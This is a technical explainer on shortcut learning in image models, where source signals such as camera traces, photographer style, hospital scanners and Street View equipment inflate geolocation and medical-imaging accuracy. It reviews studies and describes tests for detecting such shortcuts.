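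Extra pictures can help an imperfect detector identify the phone. With the earlier rates of 70% and 20%, one detection gives A a probability of 65%. If the detector's errors are independent from picture to picture, a second detection raises this to 74%, and ten detections bring it almost to 80%. The probability can't exceed 80%, because even certainty about the brand multiplies the odds by only 4. A system that treated the ten detections as separate evidence about the country would multiply the odds by 1.8 ten times and get 99.7%, which is far too high.

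The same mistake can affect measurements of brand shares, because a thousand pictures from one phone give hardly any information about which phones other people in the country use.

### When one camera dominates a country's pictures

The clue becomes much stronger when a few devices supply most of a country's images. This could happen if one project collected nearly all of them with the same equipment, as Google did with its Street View cameras. If one camera model took 90% of the pictures from country A and 0.1% of those from country B, recognising that model without error would multiply the odds of A over B by 900.

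False alarms still limit how much of that evidence a model can use. With a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the ratio could not exceed 0.70/0.20 = 3.5, however closely the camera and country were linked, and in this case it would be 3.2. Reducing false alarms to 1% would raise it to about 59. An unusual camera is therefore a better clue than one that resembles many others, even if both are equally concentrated in one country.

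*Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (2020) shows that when the link between camera and label is this strong, networks can infer the label by recognising the camera. Its labels were manufacturers, not places. The networks did not learn features relevant to the task, and they performed poorly on pictures where the usual link no longer held. In a separate test, networks trained to recognise cameras from the left halves of pictures also recognised them from the right halves. A sensor fingerprint differs between the two halves, so it is unlikely to explain this. By elimination, the study concludes that the cameras' built-in image processing was the most likely cause.

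This can nearly happen by accident in a country with few photographs. Naggita and colleagues' search by country name found only 776 pictures with a recorded position for São Tomé and Príncipe. If one visitor had uploaded 200 of them, a single camera would account for about a quarter of the country's pictures. The risk is greater for smaller areas. PlaNet, which divides the world into cells, kept any cell with at least 50 photographs, and one tourist could take that many in an afternoon.

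## Photographer signals and repeated photographers in datasets

When one tourist supplies most of the photographs from a small area, a model can recognise the photographer's habits as well as the camera. The pictures may share the person's favourite subjects, usual distance from people and taste in colour. These habits can persist after the person changes phones, and they can make a geolocation system look more accurate than it would be on photographs by unfamiliar photographers.

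Some of these signals come from a photographer's choice of subject, such as trains or churches. Framing is another signal, since two people may photograph the same church from different distances, one from across the square and the other from right by the door. Equipment and editing can also mark a person's pictures, but the most direct signal is a visible credit, usually a name or logo in a corner.

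A photographer's body can also affect a picture by reflecting light into the scene. *Differential Imaging Forensics* (Bourquard and Yan, 2022) simulated this with a person in a reflective jacket standing at the camera. They could estimate the jacket's relative size and its colour by subtracting a picture of the same scene without the person. A geolocation model has no second picture to subtract, so it is unlikely to benefit from this signal.

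### Identifying photographers from their pictures

In *Seeing Behind the Camera*, Thomas and Kovashka (2015) introduced photographer identification as a task for computer vision. They collected 181,948 pictures by 41 well-known photographers from library archives, the Magnum agency's catalogue and photographers' own online collections. The number per photographer ranged from 126 to 28,475. They used a random 90% of the pictures for training and the rest for testing.

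The researchers described each picture in several ways and trained a linear classifier on each description. They scored the classifiers by F-measure:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of pictures attributed to a photographer that the photographer took, and recall is the share of the photographer's pictures that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 1 on both.

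| Information given to the classifier | F-measure |
|---|---|
| Colours | 0.31 |
| Overall layout of the scene | 0.33 |
| Small local patterns | 0.37 |
| Detected objects and their positions | 0.59 |
| Network trained to name these photographers | 0.63 |
| Network trained on objects | 0.73 |
| Network trained on objects and scenes | 0.74 |
| Chance | 0.024 |

The table gives the score of each network's best layer. In the two networks trained on other tasks, this was a middle layer that responds roughly to parts of objects. Photographers were therefore much easier to identify by what they photographed than by colour or texture. But none of the three simplest descriptions was designed to detect lens or sensor traces, so their low scores don't show that equipment is a poor clue.

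The network trained to identify photographers did worse than the two trained on other tasks. In a map of its embeddings, black-and-white pictures were separate from colour ones, and pictures with similar borders were grouped together. Borders often come from a print or a scan, so this network may have learned partly to tell archives apart.

Two volunteers also tried the task after studying 50 examples from each photographer. One scored 0.47 when choosing among all 41 photographers, and the other scored 0.67 when choosing among ten. Each classified 30 pictures, so these scores are only a rough measure of human ability.

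The random split could have made the task easier for the classifiers. If Dorothea Lange took ten pictures of one family, nine might go into training and the tenth into the test, where a classifier could recognise the family instead of Lange's style. *Machine Learning Based Analysis of Finnish World War II Photographers* (Chumachenko, Männistö and colleagues, 2020) reduced this problem by keeping all the pictures one photographer took on a given day in the same part of the data. Its network identified the correct photographer from 12 army photographers 41.1% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing.

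The network's accuracy for individual photographers ranged from 20.1% to 69.7%. Roivainen, the easiest to recognise, had the most dogs, horses and cars in his pictures, and Hollming, at 51.4%, had the most skis. The photographers also differed in framing. A picture counted as a close-up if the largest person's bounding box filled more than 65% of it, and as an overall shot if the box filled less than 10%. Sjöblom, recognised 50.4% of the time, took relatively few overall shots and many close-ups and medium shots.

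The army photographers could not choose their topics freely, so some of these differences may reflect their assignments more than their taste. A network could recognise a place or an event and infer the photographer from it, which is the reverse of the geolocation shortcut, where a model infers the place from traces of the photographer.

A later classifier, in *A Knowledge Enforcement Network Based Approach* (2022), uses a different cue, the sharp and blurred regions of a picture, which depend on the lens, the aperture and where the photographer focused. It outperformed earlier methods by 5% to 10% on average, both on a new collection of 46,234 pictures by 46 photographers and on public collections with 41 photographers.

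Bourquard and Yan point out that identifying people by their photographic style usually requires many training pictures from each person. A geolocation network is therefore most likely to learn the habits of prolific contributors, and it will learn little about someone who supplied a single photo. A simple style is also easy for another person to imitate. A sensor fingerprint is harder to imitate, but it identifies the camera rather than the photographer.

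### How a photographer becomes a proxy for a country

A geolocation network can use these habits as a clue if all of one person's training pictures come from the same country, even without that person's name.

One photographer in Thomas and Kovashka's collection, Brumfield, specialises in Russian architecture. A model that recognised Brumfield's style could predict Russia and often be right. But the domes and bell towers in Brumfield's pictures are also good evidence of Russia, so a correct answer would not show which cue the model had used.

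In an invented example, a collection contains 1,000 training photographs from one country. One photographer took 300 of them and contributed none from anywhere else, so within the collection, recognising the photographer identifies the country with certainty. The test set contains another 200 photographs from the country, drawn at random from the same source, so the same photographer took about 60 of them.

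Suppose the model always recognises that person's pictures and correctly places 40% of everyone else's. It gets all 60 right, plus 56 of the remaining 140, for a score of 58%. On photographs by strangers from the same country, its accuracy is still 40%. The 18-point difference comes entirely from recognising one contributor. The model may also place that person's holiday pictures from abroad in their home country.

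The absence of this person's style could also affect the model slightly. The style is missing from 70% of the training pictures from this country and from all the pictures from elsewhere. If the country and one alternative were equally likely at first, not finding the style would lower the country's probability from 50% to 41%. That change is correct for this collection, but it depends on how much one person uploaded. The style's absence from a stranger's photograph is not useful evidence about the country.

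*An Analysis of Human-Centered Geolocation* (2017), a study of fashion photographs, may contain a real example. Wang, Huang and colleagues trained networks to identify the city where someone had posed for a picture, mostly using data from Chictopia, a site where members post photographs of their outfits. On one Chictopia dataset, the best network's accuracy, averaged over the cities, was 39.15% with 12 cities to choose from and 38.26% with 164, although the accuracy of random guessing fell from 8.3% to 0.6%.

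The researchers found that cities with fewer photographs also had far fewer contributors, and that the network seemed to place those cities' pictures more accurately. They concluded that having few contributors made these cities easier to identify. If so, the network may have learned to associate a contributor's face, wardrobe or living-room wall with the city. Cropping the pictures to the person reduced accuracy with 164 cities only to 35.16%, so most of the useful information was in or close to the person.

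The result fits the idea that the network recognised contributors, but confirming this would require testing the network on contributors whose pictures were not in the training set, which Wang and colleagues did not do. The extra training data may also have helped, since the experiment with 164 cities used about 70,000 pictures, compared with 12,448 for 12 cities.

### Three kinds of overlap between training and test pictures

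Two pictures by the same person may be near-duplicates, such as two shots of a fountain taken a second apart. They may come from the same trip or album and show different places in the same weather and with the same companions. Or they may come from different years and share only the person's style or camera.

Common rules for dividing a collection deal with these relationships differently:

| Rule | Near-duplicates | Same trip | Same person, another trip |
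|---|---|---|---|
| Remove near-duplicates | Removes most | Leaves most | Leaves |
| Keep each person's day together | Removes that person's | Removes only same-day pairs | Leaves |
| Require a minimum distance | Removes most | Leaves distant pairs | Leaves distant pairs |
| Keep each person on one side | Removes that person's | Removes that person's | Removes |

Keeping all of a person's pictures on one side of the train-test split is the strictest of these rules, but two tourists' pictures of the same fountain from the same spot can still fall on opposite sides. So can pictures that share traces of the same phone model. A limit on pictures per person, like FlickrExif's, does not by itself keep anyone's pictures on one side.

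### How geolocation benchmarks divide their pictures

IM2GPS, a 2008 system, searched a database of about 6.5 million Flickr photographs for matches. Hays and Efros (2015) explain in *Large-Scale Image Geolocalization* that they drew 400 random pictures for testing and removed unsuitable ones, which left 237. They then excluded every other picture by the same photographers from the database.

The rule mattered because the simplest version of IM2GPS copied the GPS position of the most similar picture. If someone had photographed a plain beach twice in one afternoon, the second picture would probably be the best match for the first. Copying its position would then give the right answer without any general information about beaches in that region. Even with the photographers excluded, this version placed 16% of the test pictures within 200 km, about 16 times the rate from choosing a database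 picture at random.

For PlaNet, Weyand and colleagues trained a network to give near-duplicate pictures similar binary codes, then removed any test picture whose code differed from a training picture's in too few positions. This filter addresses near-duplicates like the two shots of the fountain, but the paper describes no rule for keeping each photographer's pictures in only one of the two sets.

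PlaNet's and IM2GPS's scores on the 237 IM2GPS test pictures are not strictly comparable, because the web photographs used to train PlaNet, unlike the IM2GPS database, could have included other pictures by the test photographers. PlaNet placed 53.6% of the test pictures within 750 km, against 35.4% for an improved version of IM2GPS. The published scores don't show whether any overlap in photographers contributed to the difference. PlaNet also used a different method and 14 times as much training data, either of which could explain much of the gap.

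Other benchmarks also differ in whether they separate photographers between training and test sets. The Placing Task, a geolocation contest run by the MediaEval initiative, put all of each user's pictures in either the training set or the test set. OpenAI built Country211 by sampling 300 photographs for each of 211 countries and territories from the Flickr collection YFCC100M. Sampling by country doesn't by itself separate photographers, and a prolific visitor could supply a large share of the 300 for a rarely photographed country. OpenStreetView-5M, a collection of street-level pictures uploaded by volunteers, keeps its training and test pictures at least one kilometre apart. This prevents a model from succeeding by remembering an almost identical view, but it doesn't by itself separate contributors, because a driver can easily travel more than a kilometre with the same dashboard camera.

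### How much accuracy can fall

The simplest way to measure the effect of repeated photographers is to test a system twice, once with other pictures by the same photographers available and once without. Ashton (2026) did this for paintings in *Style or Signature?*. The system had to name a painting's movement, such as Cubism, and could take a shortcut by recognising the painter. In geolocation, the system would name the country, and the shortcut would be recognising the photographer.

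The collection contained 320 paintings from four movements, with eight artists per movement and ten works per artist. The method predicted each painting's movement by taking the most common movement among the five other paintings with the closest CLIP embeddings. Accuracy was 86.9% when those five could include works by the same painter, but fell to 76.6% when Ashton held out each painter's works in turn.

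| Movement | Painter's other works available | Painter held out | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionism | 97.5% | 85.0% | 12.5 |
| Cubism | 85.0% | 80.0% | 5.0 |
| Impressionism | 93.8% | 90.0% | 3.8 |
| Surrealism | 71.3% | 51.3% | 20.0 |

Part of this fall may occur because holding out a painter also removes nine other works from the correct movement, leaving 70 correct candidates out of 310 instead of 79 out of 319. A randomly chosen neighbour would then belong to the correct movement 22.6% of the time instead of 24.8%. This difference seems too small to explain the results for Surrealism, but it could explain a fair part of the small drop for Impressionism.

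Ashton also measured how often the same method could name the painter. It was right for 46.6% of paintings, about 15 times the chance rate. Across the 32 painters, how often the method recognised a painter had almost no correlation with how well it named the movement when that painter's other works were held out. It recognised Arshile Gorky's works 90% of the time, but placed only 20% of them in Abstract Expressionism with his other works held out. Pollock and Rothko were also highly recognisable, but the method still placed all their works in the correct movement.

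As with camera traces, an encoder's ability to identify photographers doesn't show that location guesses depend on who took the picture. If a country's landscape or buildings look distinctive in everyone's pictures, holding one photographer's pictures out of training may reduce accuracy only a little. Accuracy should fall more where contributors photograph different things and their pictures have little visible content in common.

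The size of the effect also depended on the encoder and the movement. When the painter was held out, all four encoders were least accurate on Surrealism, with accuracy ranging from 37.5% for an image-only DINOv2 model to 63.8% for a larger CLIP model. With only eight painters per movement, one artist can change a result considerably. These results show that the fall in accuracy can be large and uneven, but not how large it would be for photographs and countries.

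### When sharing a photographer is legitimate

Using several pictures by the same person is sometimes legitimate. If someone gives a system a whole holiday album and asks where each picture was taken, the system can fairly use the other pictures as evidence. A picture of a croissant could have been taken almost anywhere, but if it comes between two pictures of the Eiffel Tower, it was probably taken in Paris.

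Weyand and colleagues built a version of PlaNet for this purpose, using 29.7 million public Google+ albums. It takes the single-image network's embedding of each photograph and passes the embeddings in chronological order to an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from earlier items in a sequence. They compared it with locating each picture alone and with averaging the single-image predictions over the album:

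| Method | Within 1 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|
| Each picture alone | 14.9% | 42.0% |
| Average over the album | 22.2% | 68.6% |
| LSTM | 32.0% | 75.5% |
| LSTM, reading the album twice | 34.5% | 79.3% |

Averaging gives every picture in an album the same location, so it works badly for a trip with several stops. The LSTM can predict a different location for each picture, but in a single pass it can't use a landmark at the end of an album to place a picture at the start. Running it over the album twice helps, although the model then sometimes assigns the first unclear pictures to the last confident location.

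The paper's abstract reports a 50% gain for the album model over the single-image model. The detailed results imply a larger gain, since the album model's 32.0% is more than twice the single-image model's 14.9%. The body text instead reports a 50.5% improvement over averaging, although the published percentages give about 44%.

Whichever figure is right, the model can use the album without having seen the photographer before. It should work for a stranger's album because the Eiffel Tower is in the stranger's own pictures. In the invented country, by contrast, the extra accuracy disappeared when the photographer was new to the model. PlaNet's results could still reflect both effects, because the paper divides the collection by album and describes no separation of users. One person's earlier trips might therefore be in the training set and a later trip in the test set.

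### The horse and the source tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) reports that a visible credit misled a well-known object classifier. The classifier was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. It used statistics about small patches of each picture, an older technique than neural networks, but recognised horses nearly as well as a neural network did.

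The researchers made heat maps by tracing the classifier's score back to the pixels that had contributed to it. In some horse pictures, much of the score came from a bottom corner, where a source tag named a horse photography archive. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag. When the researchers grouped similar heat maps, they also found that relying on the tag was one of several strategies the classifier used to recognise horses.

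Editing the pictures gave stronger evidence than heat maps, which can be hard to interpret. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. The ordinary test missed the problem because the test set also contained tagged horse pictures, which the classifier could label correctly by relying on the tag.

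A photographer's style is much harder to find this way. The tag was small, looked the same in every picture and was unrelated to the horse, so the researchers could remove it without changing the animal. A preference for low sunlight or wide views affects the whole picture, so a heat map may highlight a mountain even if the model is responding to how the photographer framed or coloured it. Changing the light or framing can also remove real evidence about the place.

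An artistic style that a neural network recognises can be hard to describe. In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), a neural classifier recognised the styles of 89.3% of artists, but its features could not explain the matches. A second method matched styles using combinations of descriptive tags, which people could check, but it was less accurate. Similarly, testing a geolocation system on photographers absent from its training data can show that it depends on familiar contributors, but not whether it recognised their subjects, editing or cameras.

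## Cases in which a model was shown to recognise the source of an image

Some of the clearest tests of whether a model depends on an image's source come from medicine. Hospitals record where each scan came from, so researchers know the source for certain. The subject also varies much less than in ordinary photographs, since every chest X-ray shows the same organs in roughly the same position. And researchers can often get images from a hospital that contributed no training data.

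In most of these studies, the model has to name a disease, and it can take a shortcut by recognising the hospital, much as a geolocation model might by recognising the phone or photographer. Because a hospital is also a place, a network that identifies one from a standard chest image is doing something close to geolocation, even though the image shows almost nothing of the surroundings.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's X-rays

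In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They shrank every image to 224 × 224 pixels and trained a network to identify which hospital system it came from. The network was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's.

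One clue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Like the source tag on the horse pictures, it was often enough to identify the source. But it was probably not the only clue. When the researchers divided the network's output for each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image identified NIH with at least 95% confidence. This suggests that clues were spread across the picture but doesn't prove it, because each region of the output can also draw on pixels from elsewhere in the picture.

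Knowing the hospital was very useful for predicting pneumonia because the labels recorded it in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, compared with 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Mount Sinai's patients were often too ill to leave the ward, and its labelling software was also more likely to count possible cases as pneumonia.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. A rule that ignored the image and scored each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate achieved 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set. The published rates roughly explain this score. About 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the other X-rays. The rule therefore ranked about 73% of random pairs correctly, because the pneumonia case came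 from Mount Sinai and the other X-ray from NIH. In another 25%, both came from the same hospital and the tie counted as half, which brings the total to about 0.86.

A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined test set, but only 0.815 in Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's test images alone and 0.733 on NIH's. These separate scores better measure how well it could detect pneumonia, because recognising the hospital can't help rank two X-rays from the same hospital. The difference between the hospitals inflated the combined score, so the lower score in Indiana doesn't mean the network became worse at detecting pneumonia there.

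Zech and colleagues then varied that difference. They built five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, changing only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
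| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the hospitals it had trained on. When they differed, it scored higher on the training hospitals and lower on Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its exact scores are uncertain, but the pattern is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

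A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without a single error on 6,254 test images. The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images had inverted brightness and distinctive text. Because those differences are obvious, the perfect score is little evidence that the network could detect fainter traces. But pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a model built for a single hospital could use the machine as a clue to the disease.

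### Tissue slides and colour normalisation

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that a laboratory stains and then scans. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) studied slides of six cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection to which many hospitals contributed. Neural networks identified which site had submitted a slide with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network that received the patients' clinical details instead of the slides averaged only 0.623, so known differences between patients explain little of the networks' accuracy.

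Colour normalisation, which adjusts slides so that their stains look alike, made the sites harder to recognise, but the average AUC stayed above 0.850 with every method, including conversion to greyscale. The slides' textures still differed between sites. In a separate test on slides from one hospital, the researchers added an artificial staining defect to 23 of 69 patients' slides. A network picked out those slides perfectly, and its AUC was still 0.934 after greyscale normalisation, so removing the colour doesn't remove every trace of how a laboratory stained the tissue.

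To find out whether this affected other predictions, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours. They first let the training and test sets share sites, then kept all slides from each site in the same set. The second split lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, and the networks could no longer predict 20 of the 56 characteristics they had been able to predict with shared sites.

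The losses varied widely. For breast cancer, the AUC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about the same as guessing. Scores for most characteristics visible in the tissue, such as tumour grade, changed little. Some scores for rare mutations fell well below 0.5, which may be due as much to small samples as to the loss of a shortcut.

The University of Chicago was a useful test case because it was the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with other Chicago slides falsely predicted African ancestry more often than networks trained without them. This is the error a network would make if it recognised the site and used it to predict ancestry, although only three of the 20 patients in this comparison had European ancestry.

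### Hospital signatures in current pathology encoders

Researchers now often start from a pathology foundation model, a general-purpose encoder for tissue images. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) reports that all ten foundation models tested held strong information about the hospital. This result might not be expected, because most recent pathology models learn without labels, using methods such as DINOv2, and image-only encoders were among the least sensitive to cameras in the photograph experiments.

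They used 2,000 small patches of tissue from five medical centres and five types of cancer, and trained simple classifiers on the frozen embeddings. Always naming the largest group would be right 25% of the time on either task:

| Encoder | Accuracy for medical centre | Accuracy for cancer type |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 99.3% | 83.0% |
| UNI2-h | 96.0% | 75.4% |
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 78.6% |
| UNI | 95.6% | 71.3% |
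| Prov-GigaPath | 93.4% | 71.1% |

The paper doesn't report keeping the ten patches from each slide together when the data was divided, so recognising individual slides could have raised the scores in both columns.

De Jong and colleagues also examined each patch's 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Their robustness index is the number of neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre:

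R = same-type neighbours / same-centre neighbours

If 30 neighbours share the patch's cancer type and 40 share its centre, R is 0.75. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 and UNI 0.88. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2.

The medical centre that a patch came from affected predictions. The researchers classified patches by their nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours that had caused each wrong answer. If the centre made no difference, about 20% of those neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. A trained linear classifier was also more likely to get a patch wrong if neighbours from the same centre had caused it to be misclassified, so learning which parts of the embedding to use did not solve the problem.

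These encoders may be so sensitive to the source because tissue images vary much less in subject than ordinary photographs, so staining and scanning account for more of the variation between them.

Larger tests have found the same problem. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reported in June 2026 that 20 pathology models revealed the hospital of origin with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. BIFOLD carried out the study with Aignostics, a company that sells a competing model, but other groups report similar results. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises earlier work in which models trained on more data tended to be more robust, but correcting both the stains and the embeddings did not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

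*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) reports that, for all 11 encoders, linear probes identified with at least 99.0% accuracy which of four scanners had recorded a blood cell. The probes did nearly as well when every cell was of the same type, so they weren't relying on differences in the mix of cell types between scanners.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) shows the scanner's effect on Phikon-v2 with lymph-node images from five Dutch centres. Images from the three centres that used the same model of scanner formed a single cluster in the embedding space, while images from the other two, which each used a different scanner, formed separate clusters. The clusters were unrelated to whether the tissue contained cancer.

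Filiot and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Waiv, then trained the encoder further to reduce this sensitivity. Afterwards the images grouped by cancer instead of centre, even though the extra training had used no data from the five centres. Across ten encoders, the average score on a later version of the robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and performance on other tasks generally improved.

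### Source information that does little harm

A strong signature doesn't always affect the answer. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) used slides of stomach tissue from several hospitals. A classifier identified the hospital with 91.0% accuracy, compared with 52% for always choosing the most common one. Subtracting each hospital's average embedding lowered the accuracy to 70.9%. A stronger correction brought it below 60% but did not improve tissue classification any further, so the extra information it removed had apparently not been causing errors.

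*What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?* (2026) tested whether technical properties of breast cancer slides could explain an encoder's predictions of gene activity. For two of the patterns studied, these properties alone had no predictive value, so the encoder could not have predicted them by relying on traces of the scanner.

### Five phones and two makers of shampoo bottles

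In hospital images, the scanner's effect is often mixed with the effects of staining, procedures and patients. *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* isolated the camera's effect much better. Its networks had to classify shampoo bottles by which of two manufacturers had made them, using photographs of the code printed underneath. The printing differed so slightly that even trained experts found it hard to tell the bottles apart.

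Four people took the 3,090 photographs in one room under controlled lighting, using an iPhone and phones from Samsung, Huawei, Redmi and Vivo. Each person took the same number of photographs with every phone and the same number of each manufacturer's bottles, so the photographers' habits and the background did not indicate who made a bottle.

The researchers then linked each bottle manufacturer to particular phones by leaving pictures out of the training set. The first manufacturer's bottles appeared only in pictures taken with iPhone and Samsung phones, and the second's only in pictures taken with Huawei and Redmi phones. The test set still contained every combination of phone and manufacturer equally often.

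A ResNet34 network was 97.4% accurate after training on the full set, but only 50.5% accurate after training on the set linked to manufacturer. A network trained on only iPhone and Samsung pictures, with no link to manufacturer, scored 95.7% across all five phones, so lack of variety did not cause the drop.

The wrong answers showed that the network was relying on the camera. It assigned every iPhone and Samsung test picture to the first manufacturer and nearly all Huawei and Redmi pictures to the second. On pictures from the Vivo, which was not in the linked training set, it gave a mixture of answers and was right 54% of the time.

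In further tests, ResNet34 still recognised the phone with 99.2% accuracy when the researchers randomly changed the colours during training. Five network designs that used only random squares of 32 × 32 pixels scored between 66.5% and 94.8%, compared with 20% for guessing. These results suggest that fine texture was enough to identify the phone.

The evidence against lens distortion is weaker. When the researchers reduced the pictures to black-and-white outlines of the printed dots, the networks could barely recognise the phones. But most networks could no longer recognise the manufacturers either, so the conversion may have removed too much for them to learn anything.

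Two of the networks, AlexNet and VGG16, recognised the phone with 94.5% and 97.4% accuracy from pictures shrunk from 1024 to 224 pixels wide, so camera traces can survive more than a fourfold reduction in width. Randomising the colours lowered these scores to 76.8% and 88.3%, a much larger drop than for ResNet34, which received the pictures at full size. This fits the expectation that colour matters more once shrinking has removed fine detail, though the fixed lighting must have made colour unusually reliable.

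### A three-step test for a source shortcut

Together, these studies suggest a method that could also work for geolocation:

1. **Predict the source directly.** Train a classifier to name the hospital, camera or photographer, as in the probing experiments.
2. **Hold sources apart.** Compare accuracy with and without a source-disjoint split, and look for a fall.
3. **Test at a new source.** Use images collected separately from the training data. This can reveal shortcuts that run through a whole collection and would survive the second step.

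In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 had high accuracy on X-rays from sources they had seen in training and poor accuracy on X-rays from other sources. The researchers attribute the gap to features such as differences between X-ray machines and in how patients were positioned.

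Accuracy may also fall at a new hospital because it has different patients or labels diseases differently, so the fall alone doesn't identify the shortcut. The evidence is stronger when researchers change only the link between source and label, as in the pneumonia experiment, or show that the errors vary with the source, as with the shampoo bottles.

For geolocation, the new source has to be a new group of photographers and cameras in countries already in the training data, because a model that chooses from a list of countries needs training pictures from each of them.

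### Why a country is harder to recognise than a hospital

The 99.95% accuracy in recognising NIH X-rays is no guide to how well a model could identify a country from camera traces. A hospital may have only a few scanners and one protocol for using them, so nearly all its images share a signature. A country has millions of cameras, its residents frame and edit their pictures however they like, and the same phones are sold in neighbouring countries.

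*Biased data, biased AI* (2023) reports that classifiers named the source of tissue slides from more than 140 institutions with 70% accuracy using an encoder trained on non-medical objects, and over 86% using one trained on cancer types. The number of possible answers matters less than whether images from one place share features that images from other places lack. The three Dutch centres with the same scanner, whose images overlapped in the embedding space, are probably a better comparison for most countries.

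The comparison with hospitals is closer when one project, such as Street View, supplies most of a country's pictures.

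## What geolocation systems show about the cues they use

Street View is geolocation's closest parallel to medical imaging, where traces of a scanner can reveal which hospital an image came from. Google takes the official Street View pictures, but its cameras and cars differ from country to country. GeoGuessr players have documented these differences closely because recognising them wins points.

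### Cameras and cars that differ by country

Plonk It's *Beginner's Guide to Geoguessr*, a manual for the game, separates ordinary clues such as bollards and soil from "coverage clues", which depend on when and how Google took the pictures. Someone standing in the pictured country would not see most coverage clues.

The guide divides Google's main cameras into four generations. Generation 1 has such low resolution that players rarely meet it. Generation 2 is still rather blurred, with wide circular smudges in the sky and over the car. Generation 3 is sharper, but its colours are dull and its skies often look grey on sunny days. Generation 4 has the best resolution and strong colours, sometimes too strong. Google also uses a cheaper camera in a few countries. The table lists some of the clues that players look for:

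| Clue | Where players find it | Part of the picture affected |
|---|---|---|
| Low resolution from the cheaper camera | India, Nigeria, Cambodia, Lebanon, Ecuador | All of it |
| Low camera position | Switzerland, Liechtenstein, Japan | All of it, through the viewpoint |
| Grey truck, often with a snorkel | Kenya | Around the vehicle |
| Roof rack and rear-view mirrors | Kyrgyzstan | Around the vehicle |
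| Black car with a long antenna | Russia | Around the vehicle |
| Autumn or winter in every picture | Kyrgyzstan | Plants, ground and light |

All six are dataset artefacts, but only the low resolution is strictly a camera trace. The snorkel is an object in the scene, though Google brought it there. An experimenter can paint out a snorkel to see whether a model's guess changes, but can't paint out the look of a camera because it affects the whole picture.

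Players mostly use the camera generation to shorten the list of possible countries, and Plonk It recommends learning it only at an intermediate level. Players can misread these clues. For example, an ordinary camera pointing uphill can seem to sit low on the car. The clues also go out of date. Willison quotes a player who mentions a 2022 update that brought Generation 4 pictures to Nigeria, Senegal and Rwanda. A network trained only on earlier pictures would have learned the wrong cameras for all three countries.

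At least one automated system is designed to infer a country from the equipment that photographed it. *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a model that learns to recognise Google car generations, snorkels and specks of dirt. Its instructions ask it to identify the car before it considers the other evidence, so this example doesn't show whether a network would find the same clues without instructions.

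### PIGEON's results on Street View

In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) describe a system that had no such instructions. They collected 100,000 random locations from GeoGuessr, with four pictures from each, facing different directions. They further trained a CLIP encoder on captions that gave facts such as the region, the climate, the month and which side of the road people drive on. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear layer to choose among 2,203 cells of the map. Finally, the system compares the new picture's embedding with those of training pictures in the most likely cells and picks an exact position.

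On 5,000 other locations, PIGEON placed 40.4% of its guesses within 25 km of the true location and got the country right 92.0% of the time. It also won all six games it played against one of the world's leading professional players.

PIGEON's design could let camera traces influence its guesses. It starts from the version of CLIP that grouped pictures by camera type more than any other encoder in Ramos and colleagues' published neighbour results. Its last step relies on distances between embeddings, as did the image search in which changing the camera altered the results. Further training may have changed what the encoder keeps, but the training and test pictures both came from the game, so any link between Google's equipment and a country probably held in both.

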